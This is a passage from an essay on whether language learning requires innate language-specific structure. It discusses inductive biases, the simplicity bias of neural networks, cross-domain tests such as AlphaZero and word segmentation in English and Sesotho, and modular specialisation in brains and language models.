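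Research can show that a bias thought to be specific to language is domain-general. Suppose that one grammar allows ten sentences and another allows the same ten plus ten more. If the smaller grammar is correct, every sentence the child hears will fit both, which is the difficulty behind Gold's theorem. Linguists proposed an innate, language-specific Subset Principle that makes children prefer the smaller grammar. Pearl, in *How statistical learning can play well with Universal Grammar*, shows that ordinary probability gives the same preference. If all permitted sentences are equally likely, a sentence that both grammars allow has a probability of 1/10 under the smaller one and 1/20 under the larger. A learner who starts with equal confidence in both should consider the smaller grammar twice as probable after one such sentence, and 2⁵ = 32 times as probable after five.

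That calculation would work equally well for dice or birdsong, so it belongs in the top-left cell. But it does not explain how the child came to consider those two grammars. Pearl argues that statistical learning can help a child search a set of hypotheses but cannot define the set.

Other biases are hard to classify as domain-general or domain-specific even when researchers know exactly how the learner works. Pearl and Sprouse built a model that learns where in a sentence a question word can come from. English speakers accept "What does Jack think that Lily said?" but not "What do you wonder whether Jack bought?" The model traces the phrases that contain the gap where the answer would go, divides this path into overlapping groups of three, and counts how often each group occurs in speech to children. It gives low probabilities to questions that contain rare groups. The model reproduced people's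 judgements of four kinds of forbidden question, although it would wrongly reject "Which book did you judge before reading?"

Pearl and Sprouse consider the ability to count innate and general. Using groups of three is also probably general, since models that do so fit how people learn some non-linguistic sequences. Attending to the phrases around the gap is probably specific to language, because nobody has clearly found such long-distance dependencies in other areas of thought. But they leave open whether children are born with this habit or derive it from something else, so they cannot say whether their model needs universal grammar.

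### The learning rule, the architecture and the whole system

People who call a learner general may be referring to its learning rule, its architecture, the untrained system with all its settings, or the trained system. One of these can be general when another is not, which causes some of the confusion about general learners.

The linguist Charles Yang's model of language learning applies a general rule, reinforcement learning, to the innate switches of universal grammar. The rule raises the probability of choices that work and lowers the probability of choices that fail. Even infants can learn this way. One switch determines whether question words move to the front, as in English, or stay where they are, as in Japanese. If the learner is trying the English setting, hearing "What's Jack climbing?" makes that setting more probable, while hearing "Jack's climbing what?!" makes it less probable.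 Although the rule isn't specific to language, the untrained learner is about as language-specific as a learner can be, because it starts with these switches. Likewise, using backpropagation does not by itself make a network a general learner.

An architecture can be more general than its designers intended. Engineers designed convolutional networks for vision, assuming that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern matters wherever it appears. The networks therefore check every part of an image for the same small patterns. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, gave such networks tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks, turning each record into an image with one pixel for each item of information. Neighbouring pixels in these images had no special connection, but the networks still performed well. An architecture designed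 or selected for language could similarly be useful elsewhere.

A trained system's abilities are a poor guide to what its designers built in. A network that has learned only to form English questions is specialized, but before training it might have been able to learn chess instead. A commercial language model can discuss medicine and write programs partly because its training text covered both. In an argument about innateness, the untrained system corresponds to a newborn child, so an existence proof works only if the whole untrained system, including its settings, is free of language-specific structure.

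### Trees, limited memory and transformers

A preference for tree structures is the bias most often at issue, because the main-clause rule for forming questions depends on phrases nested inside other phrases. Perfors and colleagues distinguish the ability to represent trees from the preference for using them in language. They regard the ability as domain-general, since people also use tree-like structures to represent families, organisations and plans.

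They then tested whether a learner could derive the preference. Their ideal learner can represent both grammars with nested phrases and grammars that treat sentences as simple sequences, and it initially prefers neither kind for language. It looks for the grammar that best balances simplicity with fit to speech addressed to children. It chose nested phrases after as little as a few hours of conversation. If children do the same, they are born with a general ability to represent both kinds of structure, and they derive the specific preference for nested phrases in language from the speech they hear.

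Perfors and colleagues do not claim that children learn this way. Pearl and Sprouse add that a child who knows that sentences contain nested phrases must still realise that rules such as the one for forming questions use these phrases.

Limited memory seems easier to classify. Chomsky treats it as a general restriction that makes people lose track of nested clauses even though they know the grammar. It can also act as an inductive bias by preventing a learner from acquiring some rules. This bias is general in the ordinary sense, since a small memory also affects arithmetic and chess. It would be specific to language in Kirsh's lawlike sense only if the size of the memory matched the demands of possible human languages.

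Kirby suggests that evolution could help decide such cases. A bias might have evolved for learning language, or it might have evolved for something else and later proved useful for language. Similarly, a designer who tries several network sizes and keeps the one that learns grammar best has selected a memory limit for language, even though the same limit would apply to any data. But a bias can also be useful outside the domain it was developed for, as it was when the vision networks learned from tables.

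Researchers introduced the transformer for translation, and engineers now also use it for images and tables of data, so the architecture is general in the ordinary sense. It also shows little sign of a lawlike match with human grammar, since the small transformers that Yang and colleagues trained did only slightly better than chance on question formation.

Still, a transformer is better at some tasks than others. Goldblum and colleagues point out that it performs a limited amount of computation on each input, which prevents it from carrying out many simple procedures. Other researchers have found that it fails on some simple problems with recursive structure, in which a pattern contains smaller versions of itself. The designers of a particular language model may also have chosen its vocabulary, size or training schedule to suit text.

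### Why a preference for simplicity can be general

A learner can be both biased and general if its bias hurts its performance only on problems that rarely arise, which the no-free-lunch theorems allow.

Goldblum and colleagues develop this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits need a program about as long as the list of digits itself. Nearly all possible data are like the random digits. At most about two in a million strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Real data, from images to airline delays, are usually much simpler, so a learner that prefers simple patterns can do well in many areas.

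Neural networks are biased toward simple functions before they learn anything. The clearest evidence comes from *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025). Its test is like the lamp puzzle with seven switches instead of three, which gives 128 switch settings and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions.

The researchers gave a network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured a function's complexity by how far a standard method could compress its list of 128 outputs. Roughly, the probability of getting a particular function had an upper limit that fell exponentially with its complexity K:

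P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b),

where a and b are constants. Simple functions need this advantage because there are so few of them. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions, so a learner that treated them all equally would almost always choose a complicated one. In an ordinary network, each extra bit also roughly halves the probability of any particular function. The two effects cancel out, and the network is about as likely to start with a simple function as with a complicated one.

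To check that this preference was responsible for successful learning, Mingard and colleagues weakened it in one type of network by drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained both versions on 64 of the 128 settings until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. The version with the weaker preference did much worse when the target was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fitted the training data did no better than chance.

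Even with the weaker preference, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but that was not enough to offset the number of complicated ones. The two versions had the same architecture and learning rule and differed only in their starting weights, which is why it matters to examine the whole untrained system.

Language models have a similar bias. Goldblum and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early language model, gave higher probabilities to simple sequences, such as a repeated 0, even when its weights were random. Training on text strengthened the bias, so part of a trained model's simplicity bias is learned.

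These results are good evidence that a learner can have a strong bias without being specialised for language, but they are less useful for explaining how anyone learns a particular rule of grammar. Mingard and colleagues say they are explaining why large networks generalise at all, which is a different question from why one network generalises better than another. The choice between the first-auxiliary rule and the main-clause rule raises the second kind of question, because both rules are very simple compared with most functions that would fit a child's data.

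The simplest rule that fits the data may be wrong. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) argues that simple solutions to hard problems are often shortcuts, which work on the training data but fail elsewhere. The word-pair model's reliance on "who is" was such a shortcut, and most of the first BabyLM entries tended to generalize from the surface of the sentence rather than its structure.

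What counts as simple also depends on the notation. Kolmogorov complexity, for example, is relative to a programming language. Changing the language makes little difference for a large body of data, but it can change which of two short rules is simpler. In a 1980 passage quoted by Perfors and colleagues, Chomsky suggests that the notation children use for grammar cannot express "leftmost". In that notation, the main-clause rule would be simpler than the first-auxiliary rule, and a child who always chose the simplest rule would form questions correctly. The child's preference for simplicity would be domain-general, but it would depend on an innate notation specific to language.

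## The demand that a language learner also succeed outside language

A learner's designers may not know whether it suits language in particular, and the definitions of "domain-specific" leave many cases undecided. A practical test is to train the same learner on material from outside language, such as music, proteins or board games, and see whether it succeeds there too. Critics can also turn this test into an objection, arguing that a machine that has learned only language may be no evidence about innateness until it has learned something else.

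### A strong and a moderate version

The strong form of the objection is that a learner's success with language is no evidence at all unless it also succeeds outside language. The designers may have built in structure that suits language, deliberately or by accident, and that structure may explain the success. Kirsh comes close to this view when he writes that a network's success cannot show that learners need no knowledge of language "until its own design assumptions have been shown to be language independent". Training the network on something other than language is one way to show this, though Kirsh does not insist on it.

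He also describes the usual reply, which is that designers make the same kinds of choice whether a network is to learn grammar, logic or the control of movement. On this view, a network for English grammar may have to be bigger than one for birdsong or for classifying furniture, but it is otherwise the same sort of network. Those who raise the strong objection ask the people who give this reply to prove it.

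Nativists have some reason to put the burden of proof there. Ramsey and Stich quote the linguists Kenneth Wexler and Peter Culicover, who wrote in 1980 that the constraints needed to explain language learning were "quite specifically linguistic". Wexler and Culicover said that more general constraints would be intriguing, but that they would remain sceptical until someone had reason to believe in such constraints or could at least state them coherently.

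In its moderate form, the demand is only that success outside language count as additional evidence. Behme separates the claim that universal grammar is unnecessary, which success with language alone can support, from the further hypothesis that people use domain-general mechanisms for language. Success in other areas of thought can support that hypothesis.

The further hypothesis is about people, so it also needs evidence from people. Behme mentions some when discussing the networks that, like human listeners, had trouble with clauses nested inside one another. In a 1977 study by Larkin and Burns, people had the same difficulty naming nested pairs of letters and digits as they did with nested sentences. The limit therefore seems to be general in people, as it is in the networks. This is better evidence for a shared mechanism than a network's success at some unrelated task would be.

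Ramsey and Stich set a stricter condition for a real challenge to rationalism, which is that "much the same models" must succeed both at language and at tasks far removed from it. By 1990 researchers had used backpropagation to convert written text into speech sounds and to tell the sonar echoes of rocks from those of undersea mines. These networks shared a learning rule, but each could still have needed its own design. Ramsey and Stich quote two leading connectionists, James McClelland and David Rumelhart, who acknowledged that networks with a great deal of special wiring are "clearly consistent with a rabidly nativist world view".

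### How much a success should count

A calculation with invented numbers shows the error in the strong objection. Suppose an observer assigns a probability of 0.5 to the claim that learning some part of grammar from a child's data requires language-specific structure. A model then learns that part of grammar from such data. Let q be the probability that the model contains language-specific structure that nobody has noticed.

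Assume that a model with the structure succeeds with probability 0.6, whether or not the structure is needed. A model without it never succeeds if the structure is needed, and succeeds with probability 0.3 if it is not. The overall probability of success is then 0.6q if the structure is needed and 0.6q + 0.3(1 − q) if it is not. Since the observer started with even odds, the probability that the structure is needed, given that the model succeeded, is

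0.6q / [0.6q + 0.6q + 0.3(1 − q)] = 2q / (1 + 3q).

The observer's 0.5 falls to about 0.36 if q is 0.4 and to about 0.15 if q is 0.1. It stays at 0.5 only if q is 1, so the strong objection is right only for someone who is already certain that the model contains hidden language-specific structure. Anyone less certain should lower their estimate at least a little.

A cross-domain test matters because it can change q. Suppose that hidden language-specific structure would get in the way on some distant task, so that a model with it would succeed there with probability 0.2 and a model without it with probability 0.8. If q was 0.4, success on the distant task lowers it to

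(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.14,

and failure raises it to about 0.73.

| Result on the distant task | q | Probability that the structure is needed, after success with language |
|---|---|---|
| Not tried | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Success | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Failure | 0.73 | 0.46 |

The moderate objection is right that success outside language makes the language result considerably more persuasive. But even if a model fails outside language, the observer's probability is only slightly below 0.5, because the model might have failed for some other reason.

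Researchers can also lower q without testing the model outside language, by inspecting the model or by removing a suspicious component and retraining the rest (ablation). If the model still learns grammar, that component was not responsible. Inspection is enough for very simple learners, such as the word-pair model.

The value of a cross-domain test depends on the gap between the two probabilities of success, 0.2 and 0.8. If hidden language-specific structure would do no harm on the distant task, a model with it is as likely to succeed there as a model without it. Success would then provide no evidence about that structure, and q would stay at 0.4.

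### What has to carry over

The test would be useless for a machine that consisted of a grammar learner with a complete universal grammar, a chess learner, a face learner, and a switch that sent each input to the right one. The machine would succeed in three domains even though its grammar learner was entirely specialised for grammar. Nativists believe that people are somewhat like this, in that children have a universal grammar and can also learn chess.

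A useful test must therefore show that a learner uses the same parts in each domain. The imaginary machine would fail this test, because removing its grammar learner would not affect its performance on chess or faces. Kirsh suggests looking for shared representations. Networks often succeed by developing internal codes for properties that make a task easier. If networks that learn language develop the same codes as networks that learn other things, he says, there is a prima facie argument against innate knowledge of language. The argument is only prima facie because the designers' choices may still have favoured language.

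The untrained system and its settings have to carry over to other domains, not just the learning rule or the trained weights. If designers choose new settings for every domain, they may be supplying knowledge of that domain each time. A strict test would require them to fix the settings in advance, while a more lenient one would require them at least to report every change.

AlphaZero, a program made by DeepMind, comes close to the strict standard. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). A neural network receives a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses these numbers to explore promising continuations and choose a move. The program plays against itself, starting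 with random weights and no human games. After each game, training brings the network's move probabilities closer to those the search produced, and its estimates closer to the actual result.

DeepMind used the same architecture and almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. It changed only the amount of random variation that made the program try unusual moves, based on how many legal moves each game typically offers. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess with 28 wins and 72 draws, Elmo at shogi with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses, and an earlier DeepMind program at Go by 60 games to 40. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it surprising that one architecture could play all three, and credits AlphaZero with first showing that a program could be both general and strong.

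DeepMind described AlphaZero's learning as *tabula rasa*, or starting from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) replies that the programmers supplied the rules of each game, the structure of the board and the search procedure. He also questions the program's generality, because each trained version could play only one game and there was no evidence that it could use what it had learned in another. People, by contrast, can learn the rules of a new game quickly and apply some of their experience of other games.

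Silver and colleagues' account of the program confirms much of this. They trained a separate network for each game. Each network received the position as a stack of grids, 17 for Go, 119 for chess and 362 for shogi. The chess grids included some for the right to castle, and the shogi grids included some for captured pieces, which players can return to the board. Its output covered 362 possible moves in Go, 4,672 in chess and 11,259 in shogi. The search procedure used the rules to work out which positions could follow and when a game was over.

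Some of this help mattered less than Marcus's criticism suggests. When Silver and colleagues replaced the chess and shogi move grids with a plain list of moves, the program learned slightly more slowly but ended up almost as strong. The rules mattered more, but DeepMind's next program, MuZero, relied on them less because it planned its moves using a model of the game that it had learned itself. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the three board games and learned 57 Atari video games. Marcus had expected a program that covered both board games and video games to need more built-in machinery than a program for either alone.

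His more general point still holds. Success at a few tasks is good evidence that a program will succeed at similar tasks, but weaker evidence that it will succeed at less similar ones. Chess, Go and shogi are all two-player games with no hidden information and no element of chance. A program that masters them has shown a kind of generality, but the three games have more in common with one another than any of them has with language.

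Marcus also finds it ironic that DeepMind's program relies on a built-in search through a tree of moves, since nativists have long argued that children need innate machinery for representing trees. This would help linguistic nativism less than he suggests, because innate machinery that served both grammar and board games would not be specific to language. It would support the claim that children have rich innate structure, which many opponents of universal grammar could accept.

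### English and Sesotho

It makes sense to ask whether a model of language learning can learn another language before asking whether it can play chess. Children can learn whichever human language they grow up with, though the way they do it need not be any use for chess. A model that works only for English therefore has not matched their ability.

*Modeling the contribution of phonotactic cues to the problem of word segmentation* (Blanchard, Heinz and Golinkoff, 2010) illustrates why this demand matters. Speakers do not reliably pause between words, so infants have to work out where one word ends and the next begins. The paper's program, PHOCUS, has a version of the same problem. It is given transcripts of speech to children with the spaces between words removed, and has to put them back without feedback.

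For every way of dividing an utterance into words, PHOCUS multiplies the probabilities of those words. If it has found a word before, the word's probability is its share of all the words found so far. If the word is new, its probability depends on how common its sounds are in the words already found. Different versions track single sounds, pairs of neighbouring sounds or groups of three. PHOCUS starts with no vocabulary, so it stores the first utterance as one word.

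The researchers also tried adding a built-in rule that every word must contain a sound that can form the core of a syllable, usually a vowel. They tested each version on English and on Sesotho, a Bantu language of southern Africa. The scores below combine the proportion of the program's words that were correct with the proportion of the real words it found. A perfect score is 100%.

| What PHOCUS keeps track of | English | Sesotho |
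|---|---|---|
| Single sounds | 63% | 26% |
| Single sounds, with the syllable rule | 80% | 31% |
| Pairs of sounds | 65% | 47% |
| Pairs of sounds, with the syllable rule | 76% | 47% |
| Groups of three | 45% | 9% |
| Groups of three, with the syllable rule | 81% | 19% |

With the syllable rule, the program scored 76% to 81% on English but only 19% to 47% on Sesotho. The version that did best on English did worst of these three on Sesotho. A designer with only English data would have chosen that version and had no reason to suspect a problem.

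The program's mistakes explain much of the difference. In English, it might encounter "block" on its own and store it as a word. When it later encountered "blocks", it would split off the "s", store that too, and start cutting "s" out of other words. The syllable rule prevents this because "s" cannot form a syllable. In Sesotho, however, the most common one-word utterance is the single vowel "e", which can mean "yes" or "what". The rule allows "e" as a word, so the program cut it out of longer words, including "ee", which it split in two 224 times.

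The syllable rule is a plausible universal of human language and contains nothing specific to English, but its usefulness depended on the fact that few English utterances consist of a single vowel. The cross-domain objection concerns this kind of hidden fit between a model and its task, and researchers found this example without testing the model outside language.

A design that suits English may not explain the whole drop. The Sesotho text was shorter, with about 21,000 words compared to about 33,000 in the English text, and its spelling did not show which consonants could form syllables. Other programs had trouble too. One by Mark Johnson and Sharon Goldwater, which can go through the whole text before dividing it, fell from 86% to 56%. But children who grow up with Sesotho learn its words, so they must have some resource that these programs lack. Behme suggests that children use more cues,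 or different ones, and she doubts that they take the same steps in every language.

Some models have done better across languages. Behme describes one by Themis Karaminis and Michael Thomas that learned the endings of nouns, verbs and adjectives. It reproduced the course of children's learning in both English and Modern Greek, including mistakes that take a different form in each language. Two languages are a small sample, but performance on them is more relevant to a theory of grammar than performance at shogi.

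### Proteins, pictures and patterns

Some researchers have designed language learners from the start to work on other material too. In *Unsupervised learning of natural languages*, Solan, Horn and colleagues (2005) wanted a method for finding the rules behind any collection of sequences, including text, transcribed speech, DNA, proteins and sheet music. Their program looks for stretches that recur with one element changed, such as "the cat is here" and "the dog is here". It puts "cat" and "dog" in a class, treats the whole pattern as a new unit, and then looks for patterns among the units. They tested it on invented grammars, English, Chinese and proteins. The patterns it found in proteins were related to what the proteins do.

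This is a fairly direct test of the untrained system, because the same pattern-finding procedure ran on very different sequences. It is good evidence that the procedure is not specific to language, but weaker evidence about universal grammar, because finding useful patterns in English is much easier than acquiring everything an English speaker knows.

Engineers have since done something similar with networks first designed for text. *Modeling aspects of the language of life through transfer-learning protein sequences* describes SeqVec, an adaptation of a language model called ELMo. The researchers trained it on protein sequences, with amino acids in place of words and no information about what the proteins do. They then used its internal codes to predict which of three types of local structure each part of a protein folds into. Accuracy rose from 70.3% to 79.1%. The codes also helped predict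 which parts of a protein have no fixed shape.

The title's metaphor, "language of life", reflects a real difficulty in choosing a domain distant from language. Proteins and sentences are both sequences in which the meaning or function of one element depends on others, sometimes far away, so success with proteins is unsurprising. But this similarity is not a defence of linguistic nativism. If a bias helps with every kind of sequence that has such dependencies, it is not specific to language, even if it suits language well.

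Researchers have taken transformers further from text, to images and sound. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues cut pictures into small squares and gave them to a nearly standard transformer as if they were words. When trained on about 1.3 million pictures, it recognised objects less accurately than comparable convolutional networks, which are more specialised for vision, but it matched or beat them when trained on up to 300 million. Yuan Gong, Yu-An Chung and James Glass adapted the design to sound in *AST: Audio Spectrogram Transformer* (2021). They turned recordings into pictures of how much energy each pitch carries over time, and their model recognised fifty kinds of everyday sound with 95.6% accuracy.

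These results make it hard to argue that the transformer is useful only for language, so it has largely met the demand for success elsewhere. In the calculation, q should be low for the bare architecture, though perhaps not for a particular model whose designers tuned its settings on text. But a low q only makes a success with language more persuasive, and the main gap in the existence proof is still in language, where transformers trained on a child's scale of data have not yet mastered question formation.

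The picture results also suggest that a more general learner needs more data, since the transformer caught up with the more specialised networks only when it had far more examples. A learner that can master anything given enough examples may therefore not refute the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, which is about learning from limited examples.

Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi tried to show that a very general learner could also learn from few examples. Their learner, described in *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2022), searches for a short computer program that would produce the strings it has seen. It builds programs from simple operations, such as joining two strings or taking the first item of a list, and a program can call itself. None of these operations involves nouns, clauses or any other linguistic category.

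The researchers gave the same learner examples from 74 invented languages. In one, every string consists of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, so "aabb" is allowed and "aab" is not. Others require the second half of a string to repeat the first, or to mirror it. The learner worked out the rule in almost every case from a small number of positive examples. The result is impressive because some of these patterns are more complicated than nested clauses and the researchers did not redesign the learner for each language.

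In *Another Model Not for the Learning of Language*, Jordan Kodner, Spencer Caplan and Charles Yang disputed that this result has much to do with how children learn. Charles Yang is the linguist whose own model combines a general learning rule with innate switches. Their doubt is reasonable, because the invented languages have short, clean strings and a few symbols, while children hear thousands of words in unfinished sentences and must also work out what they mean. Success on 74 patterns makes it less likely that the learner owes its results to hidden language-specific structure. It doesn't show that the learner can acquire a human language from the speech a child hears, which an existence proof also requires.

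### From music to Spanish

In all these experiments, researchers trained a learner from scratch on each kind of material. Others have trained a learner in one domain and reused its weights in another. This method can show whether biases that help with language could come from experience outside language, in which case children would not need to be born with them. It does not test what the untrained learner contains.

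In *Learning Music Helps You Read* (2020), Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky trained networks on piano music, other wordless material, and computer code. They then froze almost all of the weights and let the networks learn only a Spanish vocabulary. Networks first trained on music or code predicted Spanish text better than networks first trained on random symbols, though neither music nor code had any vocabulary in common with Spanish. This suggests that the first stage had taught them something relevant to language.

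To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers also trained some on two invented languages of matching symbols, like opening and closing brackets. In one language, the pairs were always properly nested, as phrases are in a sentence. In the other, each opening symbol still had a later partner, but pairs could cross. Both languages helped with Spanish about equally. The benefit therefore did not depend on nesting, the property that matters most in arguments about the rule for questions. The networks may simply have learned to keep track of an item until its partner arrived.

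Michael Hu and colleagues found a larger role for structure in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025). They trained transformers briefly on invented languages before training them on English. The languages that helped most had hierarchical dependencies and were of a kind that transformers can learn well. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed about a third less English text to match the performance of one trained only on English, and it did better on tests of grammar. Parts of the network that were important for the invented language remained important for English grammar, which is close to the shared representation that Kirsh asked for.

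These results weaken one step in the argument for nativism. Even if learners need a bias towards certain structures before they can learn grammar efficiently, the bias might come from earlier learning in another domain. But the models still need far more language than children do. Hu and colleagues' model trained on about 1.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a third less than that is still many times what a five-year-old has heard. Children also aren't trained on bracket languages before they start listening to their parents. They do hear music, watch people carry out actions in order, and see objects made of smaller parts, but the experiments don't show whether any of that would help them in the same way.

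## The reply that specialised components are to be expected anyway

If people have separate mental parts for separate jobs, a good model of the language part should fail at chess, just as a good model of the eye would be unable to hear. PHOCUS, a program that finds words in unbroken speech, cannot recognise faces, but that is no reason to doubt that infants find words the way it does. On this view, requiring a model of language learning to succeed outside language sets a standard that the parts of a human mind would not meet either.

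Evolution, engineering and child development all give reasons to expect specialised components, but these reasons imply different origins for the specialisation. Whether a specialised model supports empiricism or nativism depends on that origin.

### Ants, bees and the sun

In *The Replacement of General-Purpose Learning Models with Adaptively Specialized Learning Modules*, Gallistel (2000) argues that animals learn with many separate mechanisms, each as specific to its problem as the eye is to light. One of his examples is a desert ant that wanders up to 50 metres from its nest in search of dead insects, then runs almost straight back to a hole a millimetre wide. In 1981 Rüdiger Wehner and Mandyam Srinivasan picked up ants that had just turned for home and released them more than half a kilometre away. The ants ran within a degree or two of the direction that would have taken them home from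 where they were caught, went slightly further than the right distance, then stopped and began to search for the nest.

Landmarks could not have guided them on ground they had never seen. The ant must instead keep a running total of its own movements, as sailors do in dead reckoning:

position relative to the nest = Σ (velocity × time spent at that velocity).

An ant that runs ten metres east and then ten metres north, for example, is about fourteen metres north-east of its nest and has to run south-west to get home. It learns its position from a single trip. Gallistel contrasts this with the learning described by associative theories, in which experience gradually strengthens connections. He counts most neural network models among those theories.

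Gallistel's example from bees is closer to the argument about language. Bees use the sun as a compass, and they have to learn where it is at each time of day because this varies with latitude and season. In 1994 Dyer and Dickinson published an experiment with bees that had seen the sun only during the last four hours of daylight. They released these bees on an overcast morning and watched their dances, which indicate the direction of food relative to the sun. The bees danced as if the sun were in the east all morning and jumped to the west around noon. If they had extrapolated from the afternoons, they would have danced as if the sun moved steadily. Gallistel concludes that bees have a built-in rule, east in the morning and west in the afternoon, and that learning only adjusts its details. He compares this to a child adjusting the settings of universal grammar.

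Leda Cosmides and John Tooby applied similar reasoning to the human mind as a whole. They argued that choosing food well has little in common with choosing a mate well, so natural selection would have favoured a separate mechanism for each. Gallistel thinks a general-purpose learning mechanism is as implausible as a general-purpose organ that does whatever the heart, liver and lungs do not.

The bee experiment is a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument in which the poverty is beyond dispute, because the experimenters controlled everything the bees had seen of the sun. Nobody can control a child's exposure to language in this way. The analogy between bees and children is also weak in two respects. The sun has behaved the same way for as long as bees have existed, whereas languages change. People also learn calculus and the violin, for which they cannot have evolved special mechanisms, so they must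 have some way of learning that works in new areas.

### Stages that engineers tune separately

A system that translates speech may have one part that turns sounds into words, another that translates the words and a third that pronounces the result. Engineers can train each part on its own data and replace one without redesigning the others. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) reviews the advantages of such modular designs, whose parts have strong internal connections and weak connections to one another. Modular designs can also arise without an engineer. In simulations of evolution, networks became modular when their overall task kept changing but its sub-tasks stayed the same, or when selection penalised connections.

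Salatiello also argues from the no-free-lunch theorems that, since no inductive bias suits every problem, designers should build modules for particular problems instead of one general architecture. This conclusion does not follow, because under the theorems' assumptions a collection of modules does no better than a single learner. On real problems, a single architecture such as the transformer can work well in several areas.

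The practical case for separate stages is stronger, but it doesn't settle whether specialisation is innate. An engineer might design one stage for grammar before training, which corresponds to what nativists believe about children. Or the engineer might train identical networks on different material and get stages that are just as specialised.

### Causes and outcomes

The developmental version of the reply treats specialisation as a result of learning. In *Rethinking Innateness*, Elman, Bates and colleagues (1996) distinguish domain-specific causes from domain-specific outcomes. For example, an adult might have a brain region that handles only grammar even if nothing in the newborn brain was specific to grammar. For higher abilities such as language, the book suggests that "most domain-specific outcomes are probably achieved by domain-independent means".

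The psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith described how a component could become specialised. She calls a structure domain-relevant if it suits one kind of input better than others but could still process the others. For example, a recurrent network, which receives its own previous activity as part of its input, is well suited to sequences. If several kinds of input compete for it, it may come to process mainly sequences, adapt to them, and eventually be good for little else. The Leabra model of the brain has this sort of structure. Its areas have different neural settings, which suit them to different kinds of learning, but no area is dedicated to a task such as recognising faces (Petrov, Jilk and O'Reilly, 2010, *The Leabra architecture*).

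Karmiloff-Smith, Plunkett and colleagues (1998), in *What Does It Mean to Claim that Something Is 'Innate'?*, answer the linguist David Lightfoot, who had called a network that learned English past tenses domain-specific. They distinguish the network from its task, replying that the same network could have learned to balance beams or catch balls, and that it was "a domain-general device being put to work on a domain-specific task". This claim is about the untrained network, so researchers could test it by training copies of that network on tasks from other domains.

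The distinction also shows why the reply can help either side. Suppose a model learns grammar but nothing else, and its defenders say that it represents one specialised part of the mind. If its designers built in the specialisation, the model is nativist, because a child who worked like it would have innate structure specific to language. Defending the model this way therefore means giving up the empiricist conclusion. But if the specialisation came from training, empiricists can accept that the model fails at other tasks such as chess, much as an adult who has learned only English fails at Japanese.

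*Rethinking Innateness* goes further and argues that knowledge of grammar is probably not innate at all. It identifies knowledge with particular patterns of connections between neurons, and cites evidence that the fine wiring of the cortex depends on experience. The philosopher Richard Samuels objected that this refutes only "tissue nativism", the view that certain pieces of brain tissue are destined to hold certain knowledge. It does not refute what he called "organism nativism", which is a claim about the whole child. Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues quote a definition he cited, by which a characteristic is genetically determined if organisms with the same genes develop it in all standard environments. They object that this does not explain how genes produce the characteristic, and that "standard environment" is too vague.

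Samuels is right that evidence about patches of cortex does not settle what the child as a whole brings to learning. But the definition he cites is too broad. Children in all ordinary surroundings come to expect dropped objects to fall, so this expectation would count as genetically determined even if every child learned it by watching things fall.

Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues admit that one imaginary case would blur their distinction between innate knowledge and an innate tendency to acquire it. A network might start with random weights but always arrive at the same final weights, whatever input it received. Experience would then only trigger the knowledge. They say that nobody has found a cortical system that produces higher abilities this way. Such a case could be tested for by changing the input and seeing whether the specialised outcome changes with it.

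### Letters, faces and objects

Reading is the clearest human example of a specialised brain area that did not evolve for its task. Writing is only about five thousand years old, and until recently most people never learned to read, so a brain area has had little opportunity to evolve for it. Yet readers have a visual word form area, and *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* mentions its role in perceiving letters. Its specialisation for letters must come from learning to read.

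The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has proposed that reading recycles circuits that evolved for other purposes, which would make the reading area domain-relevant in Karmiloff-Smith's sense. Nativists can add that most children need years of lessons to read but learn to talk without any. The reading area shows that a brain can develop a specialised part through learning, but the part that handles grammar may have developed differently.

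Artificial networks allow a more direct test, because researchers know what was there before training. In 2022 Katharina Dobs and colleagues asked whether there is a computational reason for the brain to process faces and objects separately. According to *A tale of two lexica*, they trained two networks with the same architecture, one to recognise faces and the other objects. Each did worse at the other's task, so the best features for recognising faces are not the best for recognising objects. When they trained a single network on both tasks, it divided into two subnetworks, one for each task.

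However, specialised units can also arise without learning. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* describes studies that found units selective for faces, or for particular numbers of items, in untrained networks with random weights. Architecture and chance can apparently produce some selectivity by themselves. To show that training produced a specialised part, researchers therefore need to examine the network before training as well as after.

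### Language units in language models

Neuroscientists locate a person's language areas by comparing brain activity when the person reads sentences with activity when they read strings of non-words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this method to language models. They presented 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each twelve items long, and picked the 1% of units that responded most selectively to the sentences, or about 1,300 units in a model with 131,072.

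They then disabled these units in ten models. Given "The quick brown fox", Falcon-7B normally continues with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units it produced "SomeSReadWhenISearchSome", but it still gave the normal ending when the researchers disabled the same number of random units. Disabling just 0.125% of units, chosen for their selectivity, lowered the models' performance on three language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, while disabling random units lowered it by 0.1. The method worked less well for other abilities. Only three of ten models had units specialised for demanding reasoning, and only four had units specialised for reasoning about other people's beliefs.

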